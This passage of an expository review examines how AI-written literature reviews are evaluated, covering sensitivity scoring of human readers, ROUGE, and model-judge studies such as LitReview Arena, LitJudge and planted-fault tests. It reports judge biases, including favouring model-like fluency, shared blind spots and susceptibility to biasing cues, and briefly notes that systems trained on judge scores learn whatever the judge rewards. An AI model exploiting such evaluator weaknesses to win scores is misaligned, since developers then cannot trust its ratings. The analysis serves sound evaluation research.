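The number of faults found is not enough to compare the groups, because a reader who marks every sentence will find every misreported result. The researchers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of sound sentences that a reader marks as wrong. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity,

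*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose that specialists and non-specialists both mark 60% of the faulty sentences, but specialists also mark 10% of the sound ones and non-specialists 40%. The specialists' sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and the non-specialists' is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Both groups found the same number of faults, but the non-specialists were mostly guessing.

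Omissions need to be scored differently because a reader can't mark a sentence that isn't there. A reader would score a hit by naming the missing trial or describing the gap, for example by asking for studies with a comparison group. Reporting a gap in the complete version would count as a false alarm. The panel should check the false alarms afterwards, since some readers may have found real faults that the panel missed.

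Such a study would be feasible. About 95 independent judgements per group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates of 60% and 40%. Judgements by the same reader are not fully independent, so the researchers would need more than that, but not thousands.

Researchers could test whether polished prose hides faults by giving some readers a fluent review and others the same content in clumsy prose. If it does, readers should find fewer faults in the fluent version, and the difference should be larger when they read outside their own field.

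If the argument from the table is right, non-specialists with only the text will do worst at spotting omissions. Giving them the cited papers should bring them close to the specialists on misreported findings but hardly help them find missing trials. If non-specialists with a database and a full day find the missing trials as often as specialists do, outsiders mainly lack time, and better search tools could help them. If they still miss the trials, they need someone who knows the field.

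## Can another model judge the review?

Specialists are slow and expensive judges. *LitReview Arena* used 105 of them for about 3,000 judgements, and a developer who changes a system every week can't recruit that many each time. A language model can compare the same drafts overnight. Developers therefore use model judges to rank systems, and sometimes use the scores to train the next version, which will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

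### From matching words to giving verdicts

The simplest automatic measures compare a generated review with a human one. ROUGE, a widely used family of these measures, counts the words and phrases they share. Suppose the human review states, "Later starts gave pupils more sleep but did not raise grades." The sentence "Later starts gave pupils more sleep and did raise grades" shares nine of those eleven words but gets the main result wrong. "Teenagers slept longer when school began later, yet their marks stayed the same" is correct but shares only one. Newer measures compare meanings, which helps with paraphrases, but they still use one human text as the right answer, even though another author would have chosen different papers and headings.

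A model judge receives the review, a list of criteria and sometimes examples, and returns a score or a choice. Fan and colleagues had their judge score reports from 0 to 4 on qualities such as coverage and insight and give a reason for each score. Patel and colleagues showed their judge two related-work sections and asked which was better organized, telling it to ignore coverage, citation accuracy and depth. They varied the order of the two texts, since model judges can favor a text because of its position. *LiveResearchBench* (2025) uses different formats for different criteria, for example a checklist for one and a comparison of two reports for another.

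A model judge's scores are hard to calibrate. Fan and colleagues' judge gave quality scores that differed from the average of three experts' scores by 0.72 points per report, which is more than the 0.61 points between the best and worst of the four systems on overall quality. Averaging over 100 reports cancels random errors, but not a consistent preference for one style. The researchers also measured the 0.72-point difference on the same 120 reports they had used to adjust the judge's instructions to fit the experts' scores, so the error on new reports is probably larger.

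### A judge that ranked the human drafts eighth

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao and colleagues gave 500 of their comparisons to Qwen3-235B (2025), with the same five questions the experts had answered. They converted its choices into ratings, as they had with the experts' choices. The table shows the ratings for overall usefulness, with each entry's rank in brackets.

| Drafts by | Experts | Model judge |
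|---|---|---|
| People | 1669 (1) | 310 (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 (2) | 2490 (1) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 (3) | 2096 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 (4) | 1068 (4) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 (5) | 1370 (3) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6) | 761 (6) |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 (7) | 923 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8) | 521 (7) |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9) | 251 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10) | 165 (10) |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). If *d* is the difference between an entry's two places and *n* is the number of entries, it is

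1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.467 between the judge and the experts. The rankings in the table have a correlation of 0.64, perhaps because the researchers compared the judge with the experts' votes on only the 500 sampled comparisons. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 60, and the human drafts account for 49 of that total. Without the human drafts, the correlation is 0.97. The judge ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, but ranked the human drafts far lower.

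Zhao and colleagues think the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality. Epoch AI's November 2026 tests likewise found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A preference for its own writing explains little here, since Qwen3 ranked GPT-5.2's drafts well above its own. Among the AI systems, only the two Qwen entries were ranked higher by the judge than by the experts, by one place each, and the experts had rated them close to their neighbors. If the human drafts came from published surveys, the conversion to plain text could also have damaged their formatting, which a person might overlook more easily than a model.

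Stronger judges did better without any help, with correlations for overall usefulness of 0.77 for GPT-5.4 (2026) and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). But a judge can have a fairly high correlation and still have the same fault. One that copied the experts' order, except for moving the human drafts from first place to sixth, would have a correlation of 0.82.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

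Zhao and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), judge the drafts. The two models agreed with each other more often than Qwen3 agreed with the experts.

| Criterion | Qwen3 and experts | Two experts | Qwen3 and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Claim support | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

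Two judges that each match the experts 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently will both be right or both be wrong in 0.61² + 0.39², or about 52%, of cases. Qwen3 and DeepSeek agreed in 75%, so they probably share preferences that the experts do not. If both reward tidy headings, for example, they will both choose the worse draft whenever its headings are tidier. A developer who checks one model judge against another will not detect these shared errors.

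Shared blind spots can be more serious when the judge and the writer are related models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because both miss the same errors.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their judge can assess coverage but fails at criteria that require synthesis, such as structure and research suggestions. The agreement rates don't fit that conclusion well. For claim support and research suggestions, the judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Its agreement fell furthest below the experts' on coverage and overall usefulness. The comparison is rough, because the judge received half a point whenever an expert declared a tie or rejected both drafts, which pulls its figures towards 50%.

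### Teaching the judge the experts' preferences

Zhao and colleagues improved the judge without retraining the model. Their method, LitJudge, adds examples of expert judgement to its instructions.

1. **Similar structure.** Software reduces each draft to its headings and opening sentences and maps how the paragraphs follow one another. It then finds up to three other comparisons with similar maps and shows the judge which drafts the experts preferred. These examples help with structure.
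2. **Similar topic.** The judge also sees up to three comparisons on related topics. They show what the experts accepted as good coverage and suitable citations.
3. **Research gaps.** The software takes up to three research gaps from expert-written drafts, choosing ones that are relevant but different from each other. They serve as models of good research suggestions.
4. **Verdict.** The judge reads this material and the two new drafts, then answers the usual five questions.

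With these examples, Qwen3's correlation with the experts rose from 0.467 to 0.792 for overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 for research suggestions. For coverage it rose only from 0.552 to 0.576. This makes sense because the judge can't learn from an example on one topic which papers a review of another topic has missed. The same number of random examples raised the correlation for overall usefulness to 0.634, so about half of the gain came from seeing any expert choices. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, LitJudge reached 0.976, which is possible only if the human drafts came first or second.

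It is less clear what the judge learned. The same set of 500 comparisons was used for calibration and testing, and the experts usually chose the human draft when there was one. The judge may therefore have learned from the examples to recognize and choose human drafts, which would raise the correlation without improving its judgement of quality. The research gaps are an even more direct clue to which draft is human, because they come from human drafts. A good test would be whether the judge chooses the AI draft in most of the 208 matches that AI drafts won against human ones. It should if it learned what the experts value, but not if it learned to recognize human writing.

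Zhao and colleagues tested LitJudge on AI subfields they had held back, and report that the improvement carried over. In a small biology pilot, the judge's score for overall usefulness rose from 0.59 to 0.88. The method seems to work beyond the topics of its examples, but it still learns the preferences of the people who voted. If they favor a familiar way of dividing up a field, the judge will mark down a review that uses a better one. If they overlooked an invented reference, it will learn to overlook such references too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favor mainstream styles, and recommend it for developing and sorting drafts, not as a replacement for expert review.

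### When people and judges agree

Patel and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *DeepScholar-Bench*. They compared model judges' labels with more than 300 labels from eleven doctoral students in computer science. The students' majority agreed with the judge on which of two related-work sections was better organized in 71% of cases, on which facts were essential in 83%, and on the importance of references in 66%, as mentioned earlier. Another table in the paper, based on a somewhat larger set of labels, gives 78%, 72% and 82% for the same three tasks.

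The result for organization is weaker than it looks. All the percentages in its breakdown are multiples of one seventh, so the result may come from as few as seven pairs. The students preferred the generated text in 71% of the pairs, and a judge that always chose the generated text would have agreed with the students just as often.

The model judges in the two studies may therefore have behaved alike. Both favored generated text, but only the doctoral students shared that preference. The tasks can explain why the students and the experts in *LitReview Arena* differed. The students compared only the organization of related-work sections, and the human-written ones in this benchmark average about 500 words. The experts compared reviews of whole fields and chose the more useful one. A generated text can easily be better organized than a short human-written section and still be a worse starting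 point for research.

Percentages of agreement also depend on how common each answer is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge agreed with the students on 66% of the references. The students called half of the references important, so chance agreement was 50%, and κ = (0.66 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. In most of the disagreements, the students called a reference important and the judge did not. The judge missed almost half of the references that the students considered important, so the benchmark's coverage score ignores many papers whose absence should count against a system.

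Other recent tests found that model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For generated surveys, Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 between their judge and human raters, compared with 0.70 between the raters. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but that test used only ten pairs. In *InsightPro* (2026), which compared scores for 72 AI-generated research ideas, GPT-6 Astra (2026) had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts, compared with 0.57 between experts. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had a correlation of 0.43.

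In these three tests, people and judge models compared only AI-generated work. Qwen3 did well on the same kind of comparison in *LitReview Arena*. These results are a good reason to let a strong judge model choose between two AI systems, but they don't show that it can tell whether either system writes as well as a specialist.

### Planted faults

A judge can rank systems correctly and still miss the faults in a particular review. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time to REFLECT* by planting one fault in each of a set of research reports and leaving the rest of the report unchanged, much as in the experiment on human readers proposed above. The judge scored the original and damaged versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

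On 200 pairs of reports, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). Equal scores counted as failures, so these judges were not necessarily worse than a coin toss. They may often have given both versions the same score, since one altered passage has little effect on the overall impression of a long report.

Judging the reports in smaller pieces raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38% to 55% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) from 33% to 57%. For example, it made omitted evidence easier to notice. Judging the whole report was better for detecting when the text drifted from the question, because a passage can look fine on its own. A careful evaluation of a literature review needs both methods.

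### Giving the judge sources and criteria

The material a judge has limits which faults it can look for. The table gives examples from the research on school start times and on the Spanish plume.

| The judge has | It can catch | It will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the review | Contradictions, claims without a citation, studies listed without comparison | The false claim that Dahl found higher grades |
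| The cited papers too | The false claim about Dahl | Errors in the cited papers themselves |
| A search of the wider literature | A source that better sources contradict, such as one that calls the plume moist | Whatever its own search misses |
| An expert's criteria for this question | The omission of Imre's finding, or of an important trial | Faults that the expert did not anticipate |

*RubricAtlas* (2026) includes general rules for faults such as exaggerated conclusions, ignored conflicts and calculations that a reader can't check. Its judge has no web access, so it can find factual errors only if they are evident from the text or common knowledge. Two judges gave the AI systems fairly similar rankings on several of these rules, but agreed poorly about individual answers, with a kappa of at most 0.29. Their results may be useful for comparing systems, but a reader can't rely on them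 to find what is wrong with one review.

Automated tools check whether a source supports a claim by opening the cited page. *DeepFact* (2026) also searches the wider literature for evidence on each claim, so it could in principle detect that a cited paper is wrong. But its search can miss the decisive evidence, and it sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it.

A judge that opens the sources can still be biased. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a test of judges that fetch web pages, describes two runs on the same answer, which named a Wikipedia page without giving its address. In one run, the judge opened the relevant pages, confirmed the facts and accepted the answer. In the other, the researchers added a biasing cue, and the judge opened the same pages but objected that the answer "merely describes the page without linking it".

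Criteria written for a particular question leave less room for such shifts. An expert might require a review of school start times to report that Imre's randomized trial found no change in grades. The judge can then check for that finding without having to know that the trial matters.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested LLM judges on 1,615 yes-or-no criteria for research reports. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on criteria that a report met and its accuracy on those it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, the human annotators 94.5% and GPT-5.4 91.4%. GPT-5.4 did better on format (95%) than on reasoning (86%). The researchers had removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the material, so these results show only how well judges apply clear, checkable criteria.

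The judges' remaining mistakes were mainly accepting a report that met only part of a criterion or adding a requirement that the criterion did not contain. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on average, so disagreements between them can show which judgments a person should check. Asking the same model again helped little after three to five votes, because voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

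Model judges agree less with experts as the criteria become less concrete. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists set conditions for AI-generated research, and judges including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 2026) checked whether the work met them. The judges agreed with the experts in all 41 decisions about whether the work had followed the requested direction. Agreement fell to 80% on major weaknesses and 69% on scientific quality. The study tested research submissions rather than literature reviews, but judging a review also involves deciding whether its argument is good.

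Existing reviews can supply some of a model judge's criteria. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) bases its criteria on recent Cochrane reviews, and its software compares an agent's citations with the agent's search record. This can reveal citations to studies the agent never retrieved, but the agent may still misreport a study it did retrieve. Doctors have not yet graded the 52 answers set aside for checking the model judge. The approach also depends on having a good existing review. Without one, a specialist has to read enough of the literature to decide what the judge should look for.
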